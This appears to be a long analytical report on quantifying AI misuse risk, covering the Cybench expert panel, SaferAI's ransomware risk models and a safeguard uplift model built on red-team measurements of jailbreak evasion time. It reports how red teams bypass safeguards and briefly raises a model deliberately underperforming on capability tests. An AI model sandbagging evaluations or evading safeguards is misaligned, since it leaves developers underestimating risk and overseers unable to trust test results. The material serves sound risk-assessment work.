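The panel used a compressed form of IDEA. Hemming and colleagues allow about two weeks for the first round when experts work remotely. They also recommend holding back background data until the discussion, because experts anchor on it. This panel had the 25% baseline from the start, and several early answers, such as 25.1% and 25.5%, look like small adjustments to it. The appendix gives one figure per expert per round, without the lowest and highest values that IDEA normally includes. A later study, *Toward Quantitative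 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), did collect a range from each of its nine experts, along with their confidence in it, but the workload was much heavier, with each expert giving 50 sets of estimates for a single ransomware scenario.

### The results and the raw estimates

Murray and colleagues report that the models of the time raised the crime group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. The final estimates in their appendix were as follows, with averages added:

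| Task | What the solver must do | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | Analyse a malicious script | 7 min | 28, 29, 28, 28% | 25.5, 30, 25.5% | 28% |
| Network Tools | Exploit a memory error | 42 min | 45, 41, 35, 45% | 27, 28, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | Get a command past an input filter | 123 min | 40, 32, 45% | 30, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | Escape from a restricted Python environment | 244 min | 60, 55, 60% | 33, 33% | 48% |
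| Frog WAF | Get past a web firewall and run commands | 330 min | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% | 58% |

For the hardest task, three of the five experts gave answers above the 40% to 65% range and two gave answers just below it. The average of 58% falls inside the range, but no expert gave an answer within it. The range is also narrow for so few people, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean of their answers would run from about 35% to 81%.

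The panel also did not judge a model that solves the whole benchmark. Murray and colleagues left out the four Cybench tasks that took human teams longer than Frog WAF, one of them about 24 hours, because they considered them less relevant to malware. The figure of 30–35% for the models of the time is also indirect. In tests by the US and UK government institutes, those models reliably solved most tasks that took humans up to 32 minutes. The panel saw no task of that length, and the figure lies between its averages for the 7-minute and 42-minute tasks.

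To fill in such gaps, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve by a Bayesian method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. A computer draws many possible curves, favouring those that fit the estimates well, and the spread of the curves gives a band of uncertainty. Estimates on which the experts disagree have less influence on the result, so the hardest tasks, which matter most for later models, get the least weight here. With only five points, the shape of the curve between them also depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The data support little more than a general trend, and Murray and colleagues describe the curve as an illustration of that trend rather than a source of precise probabilities.

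### Why the two groups diverged

On the first task the two groups' averages were about one percentage point apart. By the last task they were 34 points apart.

Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. It also thought that the harder tasks came close to real malware development. Group B thought that capture-the-flag tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware work is messy and involves many connected problems. It added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for such work. Both groups saw the same task descriptions, so they disagreed about how much one can infer about a real attack from a solved puzzle.

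The discussions probably widened the split between the groups. On the fourth task, the groups' first estimates differed by 18 points on average, and their final estimates by 25. After discussing the last task, one member of Group B wrote that they thought they should give more weight to whether the challenge resembled a real network and less to how hard it was. A good argument may have changed this person's mind, or they may have conformed to the group, and it's impossible to tell which from the estimates. A joint session at the end, in which each group had to answer the other's argument, would have been a useful test.

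Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's answers as a conservative lower bound, and mention that its members agreed more closely with each other. But for the last three tasks Group B consisted of two people who had just talked to each other, so their agreement is weak evidence. Group B's answers could also be lower than the other group's and still be above the true values. If the models of the time were of no practical use to criminals, both groups' estimates were too high.

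### What the question left open

Hemming and colleagues advise specifying details such as the time, place and units in every question, and having at least two subject experts review the draft. These steps may not remove every ambiguity. In the Great Barrier Reef test, two of the 14 questions proved ambiguous despite considerable effort to make them clear.

The Cybench panel asked how strong the company's defences were, how well the average crime group could use a language model, and how long the group had to succeed. The scenario specified none of these details, and each could change the answer considerably. The experts also asked whether the model could solve the task every time or had done so once, and whether it needed several attempts. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were working from slightly different assumptions.

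The experts' written reasons suggest two more ambiguities. The question was about "creating malware", while the step in the risk model covers both developing and deploying it. Some experts lowered their estimates because the malware would still have to evade the company's defences, which matters for deployment but not for writing the program.

The other ambiguity is in the phrase "hardest task that the LLM can solve". It leaves open whether a model that can solve Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools, which took humans a third of the time. One expert evidently did not assume it could, and lowered the estimate from 45% for Network Tools to 40% for Unbreakable, reasoning that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative and that the *previous* model might be more useful to an attacker. A second expert's estimate also fell. Neither should have fallen if a model that solves a harder task can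 also solve the easier ones.

That assumption is doubtful. Several experts objected that a task can take a long time because it is tedious or depends on obscure knowledge. Murray and colleagues defend human solving time as a strong indicator of difficulty for models, based on the results available to them. But *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that some models did better on Cybench's hard tasks than on its medium ones.

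The order of the tasks may also have pushed the estimates up. Everyone saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their answer each time. The five people who answered throughout raised their estimates in 17 of the 20 steps from one task to the next. A sensible expert would also raise the estimate as the model became more capable, so we can't tell from these data how much of the rise came from the order. Giving each expert the tasks in a different random order would have separated the two effects at no extra cost.

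The discussion did correct at least one apparent outlier. On the first task, one member of Group B started at 75%, when everybody else was between 25% and 35%, and finished at 30%. But five minutes of discussion will not catch every misunderstanding, as shown by the two people whose answers Murray and colleagues removed after the workshop.

### Cybench in 2026

The strongest models have now saturated Cybench. *CT0* (2026) reports that on a subset of 33 tasks, with three attempts at each, the best systems' scores rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years. AI World reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected organisations received in April 2026, solved every task at the first attempt, though Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40. When it released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already declared the benchmark no longer useful for tracking progress. Researchers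 can still get informative scores by changing the rules. *CT0* splits the tasks into 171 guided subtasks with one attempt and a small budget for each, and the strongest model in that comparison scored 56%. These scores measure something different, so researchers can't use the panel's curve to turn them into probabilities.

The panel's estimate for a model that solves the benchmark is therefore no longer hypothetical. For a crime group with full access to such a model, Group B's reasoning gives a 38% chance of success at the malware step, and Group A's gives 70–75%. However, the experts imagined a model that could solve Frog WAF but nothing harder. The best models can now do much more, and the panel gave no estimate for them.

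A developer who used the curve today would have to assign the same probability to every model that solves the whole benchmark, even though such models can differ a great deal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which helped to hide that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The panel's figure could be treated as a minimum, since a more capable model should help an attacker at least as much, but only if defences have not improved, and defenders have the new models too.

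Two later results weaken Group B's argument that skill at isolated puzzles is weak evidence of skill at messier work. A newer version of Claude Mythos has completed every cyberattack simulation run by the AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AI World reports that Mythos found thousands of serious weaknesses in real software, one of them 27 years old. These results also make Group B's 38% look low for the strongest current models. They have less bearing on its other argument, that criminals may not know how to use a model well.

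In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large-scale attack in which the attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code. One case is not enough to calculate a success rate, and the attackers may have been state-sponsored, whereas the scenario involves a crime group. Checking the panel's figure directly would require knowing how many crime groups with access to such a model had got into a large company, and what share of them then got their malware to work. These numbers are hard to get because criminals rarely report their failures.

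A new panel could at least work from harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark released in June by Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic. The benchmark tests whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges there and reach a restricted network. These tasks are closer to the steps of the scenario than Cybench's puzzles are.

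## How panel estimates become a figure for annual harm

A developer who accepted the Cybench panel's figure for the malware step still couldn't work out the expected annual damage from it alone, because that also depends on how many groups try, how often they try, whether they get through the other steps and how much each success costs the victim. Nobody can answer the whole question from experience, so a risk model splits it into smaller questions that somebody might be able to answer, such as how many attacks a ten-person gang can launch in a year, and then combines the answers.

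SaferAI, the organisation behind the Cybench workshop, has since built a full method around one formula:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success

### The six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the method as follows:

1. Define the scenarios. The modellers combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime this gives about 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past.
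2. Decompose each scenario. They separate the four factors in the formula, then split the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete. They stop splitting when an expert could estimate each piece.
3. Quantify the baseline. They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no benefit from AI, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. Choose indicators. For each factor they pick a measurement of the AI system that bears on it. So far they have used benchmarks, which are cheap to repeat on each new model. Uplift studies are more informative but expensive, and their results soon go out of date.
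5. Map the indicators to the factors. Experts estimate each factor as the Cybench panel did, taking one benchmark task at a time as the model's hardest solvable task. They use about five tasks per benchmark.
6. Aggregate. A computer turns the experts' ranges into probability distributions and combines them into a distribution for annual loss.

In the fifth step, "solvable" means the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and the experts assume the model can also do all the easier tasks. This settles two of the points that had confused the Cybench panel. Once the mapping exists, a developer can in principle test a new model and use the mapping to estimate its risk without convening another panel.

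### A baseline for one kind of ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios and works through the baseline of one in detail. In that scenario, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang steals data, encrypts the company's systems and demands a ransom.

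SaferAI estimated the number of such gangs by starting with an assumed 700 affiliates, criminals who use a larger operation's ransomware and share the proceeds with it. It assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those gangs target companies this small, that 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

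SaferAI estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. It got 150 from the gang's working hours, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay motivated. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. For both of the higher figures, it assumed that about one attack in ten succeeds, so they depend on the success rate, which is another factor in the same formula.

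The attack has nine steps at which it can fail. The estimated chance of success at each step ranges from 50% for executing malicious code to 90% for collecting the data, and multiplying the nine estimates gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting victims who refuse to pay, for a total of about $0.8 million. The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

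SaferAI checked the ransom part of this estimate against outside data. Scaled up to all affiliates, the model implies ransom payments of about $600 million a year, compared with a reported total of $813 million for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss, and the scaling relies on the same assumption of 700 affiliates.

One expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three. For the step of running malicious code, which SaferAI had raised from 50% to 85%, the reviewer suggested 60%. This is only mild evidence that review works, because the test involved one person, who knew in advance that some values might be false.

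### What the human panel estimated

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the mapping step. Nine agreed, and they covered only the ransomware scenario described above. Some questions used Cybench tasks and others used BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, and forecasters with strong track records led the discussion.

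To reduce the workload, SaferAI did not ask about steps with a baseline chance of success of 85% or more, on the grounds that AI could add little to them. This is true of each step separately, but this scenario has four such steps, and their chances multiply to about 58%. An AI that made all four certain would therefore raise the number of successful attacks by a factor of 1.7, an increase the method does not count.

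The experts disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some argued that AI cannot remove the main barrier to becoming an affiliate, which is trust. For example, the ransomware operation LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to reuse old ransomware code and work without an operator. On the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI could automate much of the slow technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want to launch many more attacks, because doing so would draw attention to them.

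Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of gangs has no upper limit.

SaferAI also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as someone who took the others' views seriously might do. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. This does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. There were also signs of inattention. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it.

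### From ranges to a distribution

Software fits a curve to each set of IDEA answers so that it peaks at the expert's best guess and puts about the right share of probability inside the expert's range. It uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities. A PERT distribution has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

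A Bayesian network links these curves. The benchmark scores at the top determine which curve applies to each factor below. If the attacker must complete several steps, the network multiplies the chances of success at each step. If either of two routes is enough and the attacker can try both, it calculates the chance that at least one works. For independent routes with chances of 30% and 40%, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%.

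The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the annual loss. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution. Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between the values, since an expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will tend to give high values throughout.

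### The same scenario with AI

The table below multiplies together the most likely values of the factors. "The AI of late 2025" means a model that scores as well as the best one available then. The last column assumes a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | Both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
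| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Loss per success | $0.8m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Annual loss | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |

The figures in the two columns with AI are based on estimates from language models simulating experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the human panel expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The mean of the human panel's distribution was also above its 75th percentile, so the expected loss depended heavily on a small share of very bad outcomes.

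The simulation's results differ from the table's. For the AI of late 2025, the most likely annual loss was $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.7 billion. With both benchmarks solved, the most likely loss was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

These peaks are lower than the products in the table because a run produces a high chance of success only if it draws high values for nearly all the steps. The most likely chance of success in the simulation was 1.6%, compared with 11.0% from multiplying the most likely values. Comparing the simulated $103 million with the baseline of $102 million would wrongly suggest that AI had added almost nothing, because the two figures come from different calculations. A safety case that quotes either figure needs to specify which calculation produced it.

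Now that the strongest models have saturated Cybench, the last column is the more relevant one for the factors tied to that benchmark.

### The nine scenarios

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used only simulated experts. The table shows how expected annual loss changed between the baseline and the AI of late 2025.

| Scenario | Attacker | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | Amateur | Largest rise of the nine |
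| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Rise, though the chance of success did not improve |
| Stealing passwords for resale | One to three people | Rise |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Gang of about ten | Rise |
| Ransomware, smaller company | Gang of about ten | Rise |
| Ransomware, large company | Gang of about ten | Fall |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading state-level group | Rise |
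| Sabotage of a major power company | Leading state-level group | Rise |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top unit of a leading state | Fall |

The estimated losses were even higher for a model that solves both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and attackers with more skill did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. Uncertainty grew with the AI's ability in nearly every scenario.

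The two falls deserve suspicion. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But SaferAI found that changes to the ranges were a second cause. Many baseline ranges have a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose the most likely number of gangs is 10, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 60. The PERT formula gives a mean of 16.7. If an estimator keeps 10 as the best guess but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. Expected loss then falls by 40%, even though the estimator never claimed that AI reduces the number of gangs.

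### When factors move together

A product is more uncertain than any of its factors, and how much more depends on whether the factors tend to be high or low together. In the ransomware simulation for late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile was about 16 times the 5th for the number of gangs, 8 times for attempts, 34 times for the chance of success and 7 times for the recovery cost.

If these factors vary independently, a high value for one often coincides with a low value for another. A rough rule is to square the logarithm of each ratio, add the squares and take the square root, which gives the logarithm of the ratio for the product. That ratio is about 200. The simulated ratio for recovery losses was 224, from $6.2 million to $1.4 billion, so the simulation behaves almost as if the factors were independent.

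If all four always rose and fell together, the ratios would multiply to about 29,000. A more realistic, moderate correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair gives a ratio of about 3,600 under the same approximation. The 95th percentile would then be about four times as high as under independence, and the mean about six times as high, with no change to any single estimate.

There are good reasons to expect some positive correlation between the factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that more criminals will probably try an attack if it succeeds more often, and that the cyber models leave this out. A shared error in the benchmark scores would matter even more. If the testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, the estimate of every factor would be too low. SaferAI expects the probability of this to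 outweigh any other parameter. Statisticians can represent such links with a common cause in the network, or with copulas, which are functions that make variables move together without changing their individual distributions. SaferAI did not use copulas, for simplicity. Some correlations could also be negative, for example if a wave of attacks led companies to improve their defences.

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps works even when the steps are not independent, as long as experts estimate each step assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones. SaferAI asked them to do this, but it is easy to forget. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of five steps against the half of companies that are poorly defended, and a 10% chance at each step against the other half. The average at each step is 50%, and an expert who used that figure throughout would estimate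 a 3% chance of completing the attack. The true chance, averaged over all companies, is about 30%, because attackers who get past the first step are mostly inside the poorly defended companies, where the remaining steps are easy too.

### What the models leave out

SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions. It lists the baseline data as a limitation because both victims and criminals often keep quiet about attacks. The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not adapt, which both raise the estimates. SaferAI suggests that a later version of the models could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards.

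Other omissions push the estimates down. The experts gave ranges for the average loss per attack, and it is hard to account intuitively for rare attacks that cause losses thousands of times larger than usual. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling such extremes separately. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody has yet attempted, because the baseline number of attackers is then zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

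A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know its effect on total risk. Adding up the nine scenarios does not give that figure, because SaferAI had to define each one narrowly so that experts could estimate it. The second ransomware scenario, for instance, covers only larger companies and the same way of breaking in.

### Other harms

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using the same approach for biological weapons. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a Monte Carlo simulation would multiply the results across the stages. There is no database of biological attacks comparable to the records of cybercrime, so experts would have to reason about events that have never happened. The proposal therefore calls for calibration training and a panel that includes weapons experts, biodefence practitioners and people who can interpret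 benchmark results. Mistaken assumptions shared by the experts would probably be a bigger problem than in the cyber models, because there are fewer facts to correct them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a much larger study, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi exercise on 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts directly estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years under two scenarios, without working through a chain of steps. The study covers a much wider range of risks than nine cyber models. But if two of its experts disagree about misuse, their distributions alone do not show whether they differ over the number of attackers, the usefulness of AI or the damage from each attack.

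### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong forum post, one reader guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome of interest would work better than modelling. The modelling team replied that experts had complained that some benchmark tasks had little to do with the steps they were estimating. The team said it was adding other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks. Better evidence would help with the experts' complaint, but it does not answer the reader's objection to splitting the question into steps.

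SaferAI recognises arguments for asking experts narrow questions and for asking broad ones. A narrow question is more self-contained and easier to match with a benchmark that tests a narrow skill. But an expert may have a good sense of how often a certain kind of attack succeeds without being able to list every route to success, and a model that lists the routes will miss some. Experts may also imagine different routes when they answer, so that their combined estimates correspond to no attack that could happen.

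Multiplying a panel's estimates of separate factors can be more or less accurate than guessing annual loss directly, depending partly on how the errors are related. Suppose a panel estimates ten factors and is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6, which could easily be more accurate than a direct guess. If all ten errors go in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 58.

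SaferAI argues for decomposition in two papers but does not test whether it makes estimates more accurate. Testing this would require one panel to estimate an annual loss directly, another to estimate it from the factors, and a later record of the true loss to compare them with. Until someone runs such a test on this kind of risk, the better-supported benefit is that decomposition makes an estimate easier to inspect. When the human and simulated panels disagreed about the total, SaferAI could trace most of the gap to their estimates of the quantities, because their probabilities were close.

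Outsiders could check some of the models' predictions. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one of the ransomware models implies that gangs will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a rise that should be large enough for security companies to notice. SaferAI also hopes to register predictions about uplift studies before their results are known. Those predictions may provide a cleaner test, because crime figures and AI abilities are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of ability.

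## Combining red-team measurements with surveyed estimates

The misuse safeguards sketch by Clymer and colleagues includes the developer's safeguards, which the cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leave out. In the sketch, the developer uses a formula to combine the red team's results with estimates from surveyed experts and calculate the expected harm per year that the assistant adds.

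The AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the sketch. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the sketch was meant to make red-team results useful for decisions. A developer cannot decide whether to release the assistant just from knowing that the safeguards held out for ten hours, because some users may be willing to spend longer trying to bypass them.

The sketch concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant would give novices real help if it had no safeguards, so they cannot argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to help (an inability argument).

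### What the red team measures

Threat specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would ask. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer them, in any order they like. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model would be without safeguards). The developer records how many requests each member has gotten the assistant to answer after a given time and fits a curve to the results.

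The developer tests account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would produce erratic results. In the main test, members keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever they would have been banned. A second red team measures how much time to add. This team can't use illegal methods, so even the measured part of the model may depend on experts' estimates of how much faster those methods would be.

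### The uplift model

The formula has seven inputs, and only the last comes from the red team.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Surveyed experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Surveyed experts |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time t that people invest in an attempt | Surveyed experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Surveyed experts |
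| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a user makes per day to that assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

For any success curve p(t), the annual risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people invest each amount of time. Multiplying it by a and D gives the expected annual damage, much as in the cyber models. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

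U = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt − aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt.

The sketch's printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses p_pre where it should use p_none. This looks like a slip, since the model would not otherwise use p_none. If p_pre were the baseline, the uplift could never be positive, because safeguards only slow users down. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise define harmful uplift as the increase beyond what conventional tools already make possible.

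The red-team result enters through the curve for the safeguarded assistant, p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, a user making Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards delay the same progress by E(r) days, so the user reaches a given chance of success later.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. A user makes one request a day, and the red team finds that each request takes an extra day to get past the safeguards. Progress that would take one month without safeguards now takes two. A user who spends only one month therefore gets as far as they would in half a month without safeguards, which gives a 0.2% chance of success.

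| Time invested | Share of attempts | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 months | 20% | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 months | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.23% | 2.1% | 0.64% |
| Expected damage per year | | $23m | $210m | $64m |

The uplift is $64 million minus $23 million, or $41 million a year. Without safeguards it would be $187 million. If the developer's threshold is $100 million, the safeguards make the difference between failing and passing. (The formula as printed would give an uplift of −$146 million.)

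The next table shows what happens to the $41 million when one expert estimate changes by a factor of ten.

| Change to one input | Uplift per year |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many attempts | $410m |
| Ten times the damage per success | $410m |
| Share of attempts lasting four months rises from 10% to 100% | $200m |
| Chance of success with no assistant is a tenth as high | $62m |
| Chance of success with the unsafeguarded assistant is ten times as high | $617m |
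| One request every ten days instead of every day | about $160m |

An error in a or D changes the result by the same factor, because both multiply the whole result. A tenfold error in p_pre becomes a fifteenfold error in the result, because the baseline that the formula subtracts stays the same.

Better red-team data can't correct errors in the other inputs. Measuring the evasion time to within 10% would put the uplift between about $37 million and $49 million, but only if the other inputs were right. (This and the other approximate figures assume straight lines between the points on the success curve, starting from zero.) A tenfold error in the number of attempts would change the estimated uplift more than removing the safeguards would.

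The formula also shows how much real measurements matter. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests in which experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse. The time they needed rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that it went from minutes to several hours.

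That is a large improvement, but several hours is short compared with a month-long attempt. In the example, if a user lost one day in total to evasion, the uplift would still be about $181 million. The delay would matter much more if the developer fixed each jailbreak within a day, as in the sketch, because the user would have to find a new one every day. Novices would also take longer than experts. AISI adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance is measured without checking whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

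### How wide the surveyed estimates are

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers into a similar model for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the resulting deaths.

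The two quantities that correspond most closely to a and D were the most uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the share of biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training who would try was 0.03 to 3 per million per year. The range for deaths in an epidemic was 100,000 to 10 million. Each range spans a factor of a hundred, so the tenfold errors in the example are realistic.

Attempts are hard to count because official records can omit plots that police stopped or plotters abandoned. Public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it, over thirty times the number of recorded incidents.

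Righetti estimated that AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 8,000. They had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, so this agreement is weaker than it looks. On several inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

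Experts can also estimate the effect of safeguards directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if there was also protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Because the 0.4% reflects both measures, it does not show what a developer's safeguards achieve alone. It also would not change if a red team later found those safeguards to be weak, whereas the uplift model's estimate would change, which is an advantage of that model.

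Experiments can improve some of the judged inputs, especially the two success curves. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected novices' laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk spanned a notably narrower range after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers. This closer agreement does not necessarily mean the forecasts became more accurate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials depend on their participants, duration and tasks. Such trials also do not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

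### Claims that rest on expert assessment alone

Ten claims in the sketch's final outline rest directly on evidence. For four of them, the only evidence is expert assessment:

- The assistant can raise risk above the threshold only through the one pathway that the case examines. (Here the experts interpret the results of capability tests.)
- The set of harmful requests represents what malicious users would ask.
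- The uplift model does not understate the current level of risk.
- The model does not understate the risk over the following month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail.

Two other claims combine expert assessment with different evidence. One is that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use, and the other is that the developer has not overstated the time users lose to bans.

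The third claim in the list has two entries for expert assessment. In the first, experts judge that the model's six assumptions are conservative. In the second, they judge that the surveyed experts were conservative in estimating its inputs, so expert judgement is used to support other expert judgement. The outline does not specify how many experts to ask, what procedure to use or how to check their answers.

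The fourth claim depends on a simulation in which somebody releases a universal jailbreak. With the example settings that Clymer and colleagues chose, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves enough time for a developer that can respond within one month. This time depends on how long attempts last and how close the risk was to the threshold before the release, both of which come from the surveyed inputs. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow if attempts took days.

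### Whether caution can replace calibration

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the model's assumptions are false, but reply that all of them "can be made conservative". If a developer overestimates risk in every assumption and the result is still below the threshold, nobody needs to know the exact values. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, likewise accepts that a suitably conservative assessment can be enough for a decision without a full account of the uncertainty.

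Clymer and colleagues advise setting the number of requests per day at an upper bound, which is conservative in the red-team test but not in the formula. In the test, the developer fixes a jailbreak only after a red-team member has used it for as many requests as a real user could benefit from in a day, so a higher number gives the red team more use of each jailbreak. In the formula, a higher number means more time lost to evasion for the same amount of work, which makes the safeguards look stronger. In the example, going from one request a day to two cuts the uplift from $41 million to about $12 million, unless the experts also raise their estimate of how much the unsafeguarded assistant helps.

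The model also assumes that users make the same requests in the same order however long evasion takes. If each request in the example took three extra days, someone investing two months would have a 0.2% chance of success with the assistant, compared with 0.3% if it did not exist. The model would count this as a benefit of releasing the assistant, but the user would probably work without it instead. To be conservative, the developer should never let the estimated chance of success with the assistant fall below the chance without it.

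The model also uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. Righetti thinks people may be more willing to try if AI makes success more likely, and doubles the rate at which science graduates try in the AI scenario. If the assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example from 10 to 20, the uplift would be $105 million, above the threshold. Setting a to 20 both with and without the assistant gives only $82 million, because it raises the baseline too. Righetti found that increases in success rate and willingness can compound. Raising only the graduates' success rate to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million kept them below 33,000, but doing both pushed the total above 100,000.

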